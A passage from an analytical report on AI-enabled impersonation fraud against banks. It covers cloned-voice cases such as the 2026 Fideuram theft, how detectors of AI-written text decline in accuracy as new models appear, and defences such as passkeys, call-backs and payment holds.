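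Altman named no institution, and his "apparently" suggests he was passing on what others had told him. He also co-founded a company that sells identity checks based on iris scans, so he had a commercial interest in rival methods failing. "Fully defeated" goes further than the public tests, which show that cloned voices got through at particular banks but not how often they would elsewhere. Still, a bank that lets a voiceprint authorise large transfers needs it to fail very rarely, and no public evidence suggests that voiceprints are that reliable.

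In March 2026, just over three years after the Lloyds test, Shearman wrote that HM Revenue & Customs (the British tax authority) and major retail banks used voice identification. Shearman did not name the banks, and neither Shearman's article nor American Banker's names an institution that has withdrawn voiceprints. The replacement lag for voiceprints in general was therefore at least 36 months, although individual banks may have dropped them sooner. Mortensen's remark implies that the true lag is longer.

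Banks seem to have added other checks instead. American Banker reported that they were working on combining voice with checks such as a PIN or a security question, along with software to detect synthetic speech. Stearns Bank, for example, said it combined biometric login with other authentication and with warnings when a device changed.

Whether this rescues a voiceprint depends on what the other checks can stop by themselves. Suppose an additional check stops 90% of impostors, and that its errors are independent of the voice check's errors:

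| Impostors the voice check stops | Impostors who pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| None | 1 in 10 |

In the last row, the bank still has a working control, but 100 times as many impostors get through. The argument that voice is one signal among several therefore holds only if the other signals would be strong enough without it. A PIN might be strong enough, but a security question is weaker because someone who has collected recordings of a customer may also have collected personal details. Extra checks also take back some of the time voiceprints saved, and software that detects synthetic speech goes out of date as other deepfake detectors do.

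### No documented theft through a voiceprint

American Banker and Shearman both warn of account theft by cloned voice, but neither cites a case in which a criminal used one to pass a bank's voiceprint check and take money. The known breaks are tests by journalists, so the time to criminal use can't be measured yet.

Such thefts may still have happened, because a thief who passes a voiceprint check looks like the customer in the bank's records. American Banker surveyed 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments in March and April 2025, and a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result. The question covered all deepfakes, so the results don't show how many attacks involved phone lines or whether any succeeded.

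Criminals may also have had more lucrative options than fooling a bank's voiceprint check. Passing the check gives access to one customer's account, often with a limit on transfers. A criminal who can persuade a senior employee to send money is limited mainly by what the company can pay.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private-banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. On 23 February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) reconstructs the fraud from a seizure decree issued by a Milan court. The sender claimed that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the news from leaking. Molesini did not recognise the number as Messina's, but the message's familiar tone and references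 convinced him.

The request was plausible. A total of nearly €100 million was normal for this kind of deal and well within the means of Fideuram, which manages €450 billion, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The message also alluded to technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly.

Molesini then took a call from someone who sounded like a senior lawyer he knew. Two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Corriere della Sera, which broke the story, gave the same explanation. No court has yet ruled on that explanation.

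To support the call, the fraudsters sent Molesini a confidentiality agreement to sign, a power of attorney that appeared to come from Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead. They had also sent the head of finance a WhatsApp message in a chief executive's name, telling him to expect an urgent and confidential request from Molesini. When Molesini made the request, each man's story seemed to confirm the other's.

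Eleven transfers left Fideuram in three days. Williams gives the total and the amounts for the first and last days, which leaves about €47.6 million for 24 February:

| Date | Transfers | Destination | Sent | Returned or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | Portuguese company | €4.98m | See next row |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | €47.6m | €13.1m, for both days |
| 25 February | 4 | Company account in Hong Kong | €42.6m | €42.6m |
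| Total | 11 | | €95.2m | €55.7m |

On 25 February the Portuguese bank Banco BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered everything it had sent to Hong Kong that day, but about three-quarters of the money sent to Portugal over the previous two days was gone, moved through further accounts and into cryptocurrency. The delay may not explain the whole difference, since the destinations also differed, but it fits the general rule that a bank can freeze only what is still in the account.

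### Figures that do not add up

The press accounts agree on the amount sent but not on the amount recovered:

| Account | Sent | Recovered or frozen | Missing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' sources | €95m | About €53m | €36m | About €6m |
| il Giornale | €95m | €59m | €36m | None |
| Williams, from the decree | €95.2m | €55.7m | €39.5m | None |

Reuters does not explain what happened to the remaining €6 million. Rounding is one possible cause. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports €13 million frozen in Portugal and more than €40 million blocked in China. Those round numbers add up to €53 million, while the more exact amounts in the decree add up to almost €56 million. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives the same two sums for Portugal and China, so its €59 million figure may just be €95 million minus €36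 million.

The decree's figures are the most precise and the only ones with a breakdown, though Williams reports them second-hand. A fair estimate of the missing money is €36–39.5 million, or about 38–42% of the total. Recovering the rest is a fairly good result for payment fraud. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of their losses from fraudulent payments in 2024, down from 41% the year before. Fideuram also fell short of that threshold, having recovered or frozen less than 60%.

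### What failed and what caught the transfers

Several safeguards failed besides Molesini's recognition of the lawyer's voice. The unfamiliar phone number was a warning. The documents should have been hard to fake convincingly, but apparently were not. The bank had two senior people involved in the payments, which would normally protect it against one person's mistake. But that protection depends on the two judging separately, and the fraudsters had contacted both. Nobody seems to have checked the story with the real Messina or lawyer in time, for instance by calling back on a known number.

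The cloned voice was therefore one part of a larger deception, and it is impossible to tell whether the fraud would have worked without it. It most likely helped by removing doubt. The 2024 theft in Hong Kong was similar. According to Il Post, the employee there was suspicious of the first message, then joined a video conference in which a deepfake of the finance chief confirmed the request. In both cases, a person had a reason to hesitate but trusted a familiar voice or face.

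Accounts differ on who caught the transfers. Reuters' sources say Fideuram quickly detected irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. According to Williams, Banco BPI in Portugal raised the alarm and Fideuram's internal checks followed. Both could be partly true, since a warning from Banco BPI would have led Fideuram to look for irregularities and contact the other banks. If the decree's sequence is right, the first control that worked was at the receiving bank, whose staff had never heard the voice. That control dealt with the transactions themselves, so the quality of the clone didn't affect it.

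The fraudsters' slow pace also helped. Jagtiani and colleagues write that deepfake-enabled frauds often finish in under 90 minutes, and that some fake executives obtain a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. At Fideuram, the transfers began on the first day and continued for two more. If all eleven had gone out within 90 minutes, much more of the money would probably have moved on before the warning came.

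### Criminal use since 2019

Many frauds with cloned voices were reported before the Fideuram case. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a caller he believed was the chief executive of his German parent company asked him to. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, and the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the caller had used AI.

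In October 2021, Forbes reported a much larger case from early 2020, in which fraudsters cloned a company director's voice and persuaded a manager to approve transfers of $35 million. The manager had spoken to the real director before and noticed nothing wrong on the call. Jagtiani and colleagues date the fraud to October 2021, but that is the date of the Forbes article they cite.

In 2025 callers imitated an Italian minister and got nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, according to Reuters. He later recovered it.

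| Date of fraud | Became public | Voice imitated | Sent | Who said it was AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | August 2019 | Head of parent company | €220,000 | The victim's insurer |
| Early 2020 | October 2021 | Company director | $35 million | Investigators, in a court filing |
| 2025 | 2025 | Italian minister | Nearly €1 million | Press reports |
| February 2026 | September 2026 | Lawyer known to the victim | €95 million | Reuters' sources and Corriere della Sera |

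The two earliest frauds came three to four years before ElevenLabs opened its service, so this kind of crime did not start with cheap public cloning. If the insurer was right that the call to the energy firm used a cloned voice, criminal use began about two years after Lyrebird's demonstration in April 2017. An insurer's word is not strong proof, and a good human mimic might have managed the same call. Without that case, the interval is almost three years.

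Fraudsters could start early because the sums were large enough to pay for specialist work. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a Europol finding that criminals were willing to pay $16,000 for custom deepfake services. That is too much to spend on breaking into an average current account, but very little compared with €95 million. Cheaper tools therefore matter most for smaller frauds, which newspapers rarely cover individually.

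The amounts in the table do not show a trend, because a few cases reach the press largely for their size or the victim's fame. The delays before cases became public are more informative. The $35 million case took well over a year, and Fideuram's took seven months, even though Molesini resigned in March. He cited personal reasons, and the bank offered no other explanation at the time. Other frauds from 2025 and 2026 may still be unknown.

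Newspapers can also report AI use on thin evidence. Milan prosecutors are investigating two more frauds against banks, one of about €24 million in May 2026 and another of about €2 million. Il Giornale reports that voice cloning was central to both. But Businessonline.it's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) cautions that the published account of the larger case clearly describes only e-mails that seemed to come from a colleague, and does not establish that anyone cloned a voice. That case is better left out of counts of cloned-voice frauds until prosecutors release more details.

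### What official loss figures count

The FBI first made AI a separate category in its annual internet-crime figures in April 2026. Those figures come from victims' complaints, so a fraud can count as AI-related only if somebody noticed or suspected AI. The most convincing voice clones are the most likely to go uncounted, while some victims will blame AI for an ordinary impersonation. The category also includes AI fraud that doesn't involve voices. It will be more useful once there are several years of figures to compare, although growing awareness of AI will still affect the count.

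UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, counts payment fraud that its members report. Its 2026 report put 2025 losses at £1.28 billion, up 4%, and cases at nearly 4.1 million, up 11%, according to News in the Channel's *Security Experts Warn Rising Risk of AI-Powered Voice Fraud*. The average loss was a little over £300, so most of these cases were unlike the Fideuram case. The headline figures do not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not.

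UK Finance's figures separate two kinds of fraud, and cloned voices can be used in both. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes a payment without the customer's permission, for example by getting past a voiceprint check. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the customer into making the payment, as happened at Fideuram. UK Finance says banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That implies unauthorised losses of about £720 million, which leaves roughly £560 million of total losses for authorised fraud. The figures don't show how much of either sum, if any, involved cloned voices.

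A 4% rise in all payment fraud cannot confirm UK Finance's earlier prediction that AI-generated fraud would become the fastest-growing risk, although News in the Channel quotes the head of FARx, a voice-biometrics company, as saying that the report does. If anything, the previous year's figures point the other way. Jagtiani and colleagues report that British losses to authorised fraud fell 2% to just over £450 million in 2024, and the number of cases fell 20%, even though cheap voice cloning was publicly available all year. Frauds that used it may still have increased, but not by enough to outweigh the decline in other authorised fraud.

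Forecasts cannot replace these missing numbers. American Banker cites a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that US fraud losses enabled by generative AI will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure nearly equals the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded that year for all internet crime, so it almost certainly includes much fraud that involved no AI.

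## Detectors of AI-written text

The Fideuram fraud began with a written message, as many frauds do. Criminals can use language models to write scam e-mails, fake customer reviews and supporting letters for forged applications. In principle, text detectors could help mail providers, review sites and banks spot this text.

Most public evidence about these detectors comes from schools and scientific publishing. There is less evidence from fraud, and it mostly concerns how much criminals use AI. Columbia Engineering reported on a study in which a detector classified 51% of spam e-mails from April 2025 as written by language models. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy. Attackers used the models mainly to correct typos and grammar.

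Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) did not use detectors in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* because the evidence that these tools can recognise AI-written reviews is mixed. Instead, they compared reviews linked to a confirmed purchase with unverified ones, using more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. In the week after OpenAI released a new model, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. Price cuts had no such effect. One explanation is that firms used the new models to attack competitors, but the method can't show that AI wrote any particular review.

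### Two ways to judge a text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to surprise another language model less than a person's does. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(word *i*, given the words before it) ]

Here *N* is the number of words, and *p* is the probability that a scoring model predicted for each word. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in fifty, it is 50. A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

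Perplexity also depends on the subject. Human text full of stock phrases is predictable, while machine text about something odd is unpredictable. Binoculars, one of the best statistical detectors, corrects for this with a second, similar model, as David explains in the University of Waterloo thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026). Binoculars divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by a measure of how much the two models' predictions for that text differ. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

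Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, like most deepfake detectors. Many start from a fairly small language model such as RoBERTa, and they too struggle with generators absent from their training data.

Statistical detectors go stale even though they need no labelled examples. They work best when the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the text, and that resemblance fades as new models come out.

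### OpenAI's classifier, January to July 2023

On 31 January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI launched a classifier to help teachers recognise AI-written homework. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, warned that "it will be wrong sometimes", according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. The law firm Foley & Lardner reported at the time that, in OpenAI's own tests, the tool had caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

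If a teacher had run the detector on 100 essays, 20 of them AI-written, it would have flagged about five of the AI-written essays and about seven of the 80 human-written ones, so most of the flags would have been wrong.

The classifier lasted less than six months, but it had never worked well, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a good text detector goes stale.

### Old detectors, new models

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how detectors age. It ran 14 detection methods on texts from 29 versions of seven model families. Each version produced 150 texts in each of five areas: news, stories, medical answers, social-media posts and academic writing.

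To summarise the results, they chose one version of each family as a baseline. They then calculated the average change in AUROC on the other versions (μ) and the spread of those changes (σ, the standard deviation), and combined them:

generalization score = 100 × μ ÷ (σ + 1)

A negative score means the detector did worse on the other versions. For example, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used statistical detector, fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points across the GPT-4o family, with a spread of 2.7 points. The detector's score is therefore 100 × (−0.037) ÷ 1.027, or −3.6.

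The score is nearly the same as the plain average because the formula adds 1 to the spread, which is much smaller than 1. Oddly, if two detectors decline by the same amount on average, the more erratic one gets a slightly better score.

Twelve of the 14 methods had a negative overall score, with the worst at −7.7. Those scores include models that outside developers had retrained or shrunk, which caused some of the largest falls. Among official releases, Fast-DetectGPT had its worst result on Claude Haiku, where its AUROC fell from 91% on the March 2024 version to 65% on the October 2024 version. On the same texts, a classifier called RADAR fell only from 84% to 82%.

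Newer models were not always harder to detect. Within the Llama 3 family, 12 of the 14 detection methods did better on the other versions than on the baseline. Some of those versions are very small, and Fast-DetectGPT scored higher on them, so size may explain part of the improvement.

David measured recall as well as AUROC. With Binoculars set to flag 1% of human texts wrongly, its recall on four OpenAI models was:

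| Kind of text | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4.1 (2025) | o4-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 41% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Stories | 99% | 40% | 27% | 30% |

Binoculars still had an AUROC of 88% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-4.1 on the academic texts where it caught nothing, so a looser threshold would catch many of them. But David's accuracy figure for GPT-4o's academic texts was 81%, so about one verdict in five was still wrong.

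Classifiers did far better when David trained them on text from the same model they had to detect, typically catching 95% or more. They did much worse on later models. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 97% of that model's texts, 92% of GPT-4o's, 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same month, so something other than age must explain the gap between 57% and 22%.

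### Sudden failures

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) offer an explanation in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. They then trained RoBERTa classifiers under several maintenance routines, again allowing 1% false positives.

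| Trained on | Recall |
|---|---|
| The model under test | 99.9% (median) |
| The model under test and its predecessors | 99.3% (median) |
| Its predecessors only | Above 85% for 18 of 20 models; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| GPT-4 only (June 2023) | At most 0.6% for every OpenAI model from GPT-5 on |
| Qwen2.5 only (September 2024) | 86% for Qwen3.8 (August 2026) |

The third row shows the usual situation on the day a new model comes out. Most releases reduced recall by a limited amount, but two reduced it drastically: GPT-5 in August 2025 and Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable model from Meta, a year later. The detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still worked well after almost two years. A half-life like those calculated for image and video detectors would be misleading here, because recall can stay high for years or vanish with one release.

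Vocabulary predicted the failures fairly well. The more two models differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). The relationship held after the researchers allowed for the time between releases. Operators could therefore compare a new model's vocabulary with that of older ones at release to decide whether their detector needs an urgent retest. Nakajima and Mizuno have not yet tested this on later releases.

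Like image detectors, text detectors trained only on the newest generators miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on text from OpenAI's three latest models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) tested detectors on essays from OpenAI models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found that detection carried over well among several of them. It tested only essays, so the results may differ for other kinds of writing.

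### Changes of subject and prompt

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) varied the model, the prompt and the type of text separately. They had seven models write scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, using six styles of prompt, and trained a separate classifier for each combination. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test data matched the training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

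- Across models, accuracy was mostly stable. The main exception was that classifiers trained on Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama.
- Across prompts, one of the six styles reduced accuracy to 80–89%, and the others made little difference.
- Across subjects, accuracy fell as low as 57%, for classifiers trained on abstracts and tested on news.

The change of subject reduced detection performance the most, so a good score on student essays doesn't show that a detector will work on loan applications or scam e-mails.

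The researchers also measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, to look for a cause. Several were related to how well detection carried over between models. None remained clearly related to the losses between subjects once the researchers corrected for having tested so many, so those losses probably have no single cause.

### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors can retrain them as new models appear, and their products do much better than most research detectors on straightforward AI text. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The test included 495 passages written by 99 human authors before 2022. Epoch AI also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from simple prompts and another 297 passages, each in the style of one of the authors.

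| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Style imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors were close to perfect on plain AI text. When the models imitated an author, the detectors missed up to about one passage in five overall, with 24–29% missed in scientific writing and 1–5% in fiction.

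Epoch AI's scoring was somewhat harsh on Pangram and GPTZero because it counted their "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting those verdicts as detections would lower the two products' miss rates on imitations to 6% and 9%. The samples are also small, with only 99 passages behind each figure for scientific imitations.

Originality.ai's results are rare evidence of how a commercial detector ages. In *Is GPT-5.2 Content Detectable?*, the company reported that its detectors were 97–98% accurate on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, although they had not been trained on that model. The figure is the seller's own, and the company gave no separate false positive rate. Epoch AI's independent test used a detector with the same version number as one of those, Turbo 3.0.2, and it missed only one of 297 plain texts from three models newer than GPT-5.2. If the matching number means the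 software was unchanged, the detector went about six months and another round of model releases with no visible loss of accuracy on plain text.

Commercial detectors did much worse on rewritten text. Nakajima and Mizuno also ran Pangram 3.3.2, the version Epoch AI used, on their abstracts. It missed about a third of the rewrites, even with "AI-assisted" verdicts counted as detections. The miss rate had no significant relationship with a model's release date. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, the lowest rate for any model, although GPT-5 had defeated the researchers' own detectors when it was new to them.

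The two tests suggest that, for a maintained detector, how someone asks for a text can matter more than how new the model is. Pangram caught every plain text from three recent models but missed many rewrites from much older ones. The material may explain part of the difference. A rewritten abstract keeps a human author's facts and argument, and scientific prose was also the hardest kind of text in Epoch AI's test.

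A new model can still defeat a maintained detector. Pangram missed 79.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. Meta put the model online in August 2026, and Nakajima and Mizuno published their result in October, so the time to first break was about two months.

Pangram had retired the version by then. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) dates the release of version 3.3 to May 2026, and the company withdrew 3.3.2 on 30 September, so the 3.3 line lasted about five months. Nakajima and Mizuno did not test its successor. A customer who checked Pangram's accuracy in May would have had to check it again after Muse-Glimmer came out, and once more when the software changed.

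Fraud raises further difficulties that tests on long English texts do not capture:

- Many scam messages and reviews are short. In a University of Chicago study, all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. Pangram still did well on short texts, missing at most 2% of AI-written restaurant reviews, according to The Decoder.
- Criminals write in many languages. Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations from what the product is meant to judge, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out.

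General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for dedicated detectors. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders' (2025)* reported that neither people nor leading language models could tell real product reviews from AI-written ones.

### The cost of false accusations

Low false positive rates matter most when a verdict has serious consequences. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track of submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them without review. Nakajima and Mizuno give this as 18.4% of the track, which implies about 970 submissions. If people had written all 970 without AI, detectors with different false positive rates would have wrongly flagged very different numbers:

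| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Authors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Pangram on 5,000 old abstracts | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | Limit proposed in the Chicago study | 5 |
| 1% | Usual setting in research | 10 |
| 3.8% | Originality.ai in Epoch AI's test | 37 |
| 9% | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 87 |

In the Chicago study, *Artificial writing and automated detection*, Pangram was the only detector that stayed within the 0.5% limit on false positives and still caught AI text reliably. Avoiding false positives can mean missing more AI text. When tested on rewrites, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed a third of the AI versions.

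Using more detectors catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together, one for each AI model, and allowed each a 1% false positive rate. The detectors caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

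Very strict settings can also make a detector unreliable in a way its average score doesn't show. David trained the same design three times on texts from eight models, changing only the random starting point, and allowed 0.1% false positives. The three versions caught 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts, so an operator who tested one version would have learned little about the others.

Research cited by Nakajima and Mizuno found that some detectors wrongly flag non-native writers of English more often than native writers. Accuracy also depends on the product. In a test by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, some detectors cleared every human text and others got every one wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

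Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't reliably identify fraud for a bank, because honest customers also use language models. David cites a British survey in which 92% of students used AI tools in their studies. If many genuine applicants have a chatbot write their letters, an AI-written letter is weak evidence of fraud. It might justify a closer look at the applicant's documents or payment history, but it would be a poor reason to refuse an account.

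## Checks that do not judge whether a face, voice or text is real

A bank can also use checks that don't depend on how a customer looks, sounds or writes. It can check whether a login comes from the customer's own phone, whether a supplier confirms new account details when called back, or whether a payment is unusual enough to hold for a day. Better generators do not directly weaken these checks, but most of the checks eventually depend on establishing who somebody is, usually when a phone is lost or a customer has already believed a lie.

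### Keys held on a device

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a phone or computer creates for one website. The website stores the public key, and the user keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a new challenge. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. A security key is a small, separate device that does the same job.

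No imitation of a voice or face can produce the signature. The device also ties each key to the real site's address, so it will not log in to a fake site even if the user believes it is real.

The best field measurement comes from Google and predates modern AI generators. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined the extra checks Google shows when a login looks suspicious. Its data on attacks from February to May 2018 cover 300,000 challenges shown to bots, 50,867 shown to phishers (who trick people into revealing passwords) and 453 shown to attackers who had singled out a particular person.

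| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Too few to measure |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Name the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few to measure |

The 100% figure for security keys rests on only about 12 phishing attempts, judging by the paper's error margin, so the true success rate of such attempts could have been as high as 22%. Google also chose each challenge according to what the account owner had set up, so the comparison was not randomised. The better reason to trust security keys is that their design stops them from working on a fake site.

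Recent figures on passkeys mostly measure adoption, and none of those cited here shows how much fraud passkeys prevent. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 36% of accounts at participating companies had a passkey, and 26% of sign-ins used one. The alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys, also reported that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, against 63% for other methods. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Businesses seem to be further behind, as only 13% of organisations in one survey had deployed passkeys at scale, according to Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*.

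### Lost phones and older logins

A passkey shows that a login comes from a registered device, but not who registered it. If a fraudster opens an account with a deepfake selfie, a passkey will protect the fraudster's access to that account. The same problem arises when someone adds a new device to an existing account, and a bank may fall back on a selfie and a liveness check to verify who they are.

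Many services also keep their older login methods. In July 2026 Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national login for government and private services. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) notes that face verification and text-message codes remain available so that people can still log in. A fraudster who can pass the face check may therefore never need the passkey.

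Account recovery is the hardest case, because the owner may have lost the device that holds the key. Google's 2018 data show how badly personal questions separate owners from thieves. The table counts only people who gave an answer:

| Question | Phishers who answered correctly | Owners who answered correctly during recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number on file | 92% | 83% |
| Date the account was created | 30% | 34% |
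| Security question | 22% | 38% |

Phishers did better than account owners on questions about phone numbers, probably because they had already tricked victims into revealing them. The two groups did about equally well on the account's creation date. They did not all face these questions in the same circumstances, so small differences mean little, but a good test would produce large ones. Doerfler and colleagues explain that Google compensates by asking several questions in a row and blocking recovery attempts from high-risk devices. It also withholds some of the weakest options from accounts with two-factor authentication.

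Some passkeys sync through the user's account with a company such as Apple or Google, so a replacement phone can fetch them. This makes lockouts rarer, but the passkeys then depend on how well that company handles account recovery.

### Signed records for photos and video

The same kind of cryptography can protect media. A camera or editing program signs a file together with a record of its origin and edits, and anyone can later check whether the file still matches the signature. Better AI generators do not make the signature easier to forge. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies.

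A valid signature shows which key signed the file, but not whether the scene was genuine. Somebody still has to decide which cameras, programs and organisations to trust with keys. This is another judgement of identity, but a standards body can make it once for a whole product line instead of once per customer.

Missing records are the larger problem for a bank, because most genuine photos have no signed record and many websites strip the records from uploads. A bank that refused unsigned photos would turn away most honest applicants. A signed record can therefore support a claim that a picture is genuine, but a missing record is little evidence that it is fake. Measurements of how much fraud signed records prevent are also lacking.

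### Call-backs and second approvers

An employee who gets an urgent payment request can hang up and call the supposed sender on a number the company already has. A cloned voice does not help the fraudster here, because the real person answers. Companies can also require a second employee to approve large payments.

Published measurements of how much fraud these two procedures stop are hard to find. The closest evidence probably comes from Google's phone prompt, which asks the account owner to approve a login on a separate device. It stopped 90% of targeted attempts, while text-message codes stopped 76%, a difference unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.002). The prompt shows the type and location of the device logging in, while a text message gives only a code. This suggests that a confirmation works better when people can see what they are confirming. Some owners presumably approved the attacker's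 login anyway, so a separate channel does not rule out deception. The 90% figure should not be applied to payments, which involve different decisions.

Checking a payment request with the supplier can come too late to prevent a loss. In business e-mail compromise, fraudsters pose as suppliers, clients or executives to redirect company payments. Singapore police figures put losses from this fraud at S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, almost triple the earlier level, across 262 cases, or about S$219,000 per case. According to the Singapore Police Force, victims of one common version discover the fraud when the real supplier chases a late payment or when they check with it themselves. By then the company has already paid. The figures do not cover how many victims had a call-back rule, or how many frauds such rules prevented.

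A call-back works only if the phone number on file is correct, so the company must also check who is asking before it changes that number. A second approver adds little protection if they hear only the first approver's account, or if the fraudsters have deceived both, as happened at Fideuram.

### Holding unusual payments

Since 15 October 2025, banks in Singapore have rejected some large transfers or held them for at least 24 hours. The rule applies when more than half the balance of an account with at least S$50,000 would leave within 24 hours, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025). Because the rule is based on the amount and timing of transfers, it applies however convincing a deepfake is.

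Scam losses in Singapore have fallen, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the drop to the hold. The police reported losses of S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 and S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of 17.9%. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) puts losses for the whole of 2025 at S$913.1 million, which leaves about S$413 million for the second half. Losses had therefore already fallen by late 2025 and barely changed in the first half of 2026, the first half-year in which the rule applied throughout. One large bank, DBS, had started a similar hold in June 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore, so holds may have contributed to the earlier fall. Singapore also blocked scam websites, limited SIM cards and introduced caning for scammers, and no published figure separates the effects of these measures.

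A 24-hour hold is also far too short for some victims, who still believe the scammer when it ends. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams. Since July 2025 the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people they cannot convince that they are being scammed. By mid-February 2026 they had issued 12 such orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had lapsed after the maximum of five extensions, and the police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk.

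Scammers can also avoid bank transfers by taking gold, which is harder for the authorities to trace. The Star reported at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims bought gold bars and handed them over.

Britain relies more on banks' suspicions of fraud. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. Delaying a payment matters because little money is recovered after it leaves. Sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims under Britain's reimbursement rule, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

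### Making banks pay for the fraud

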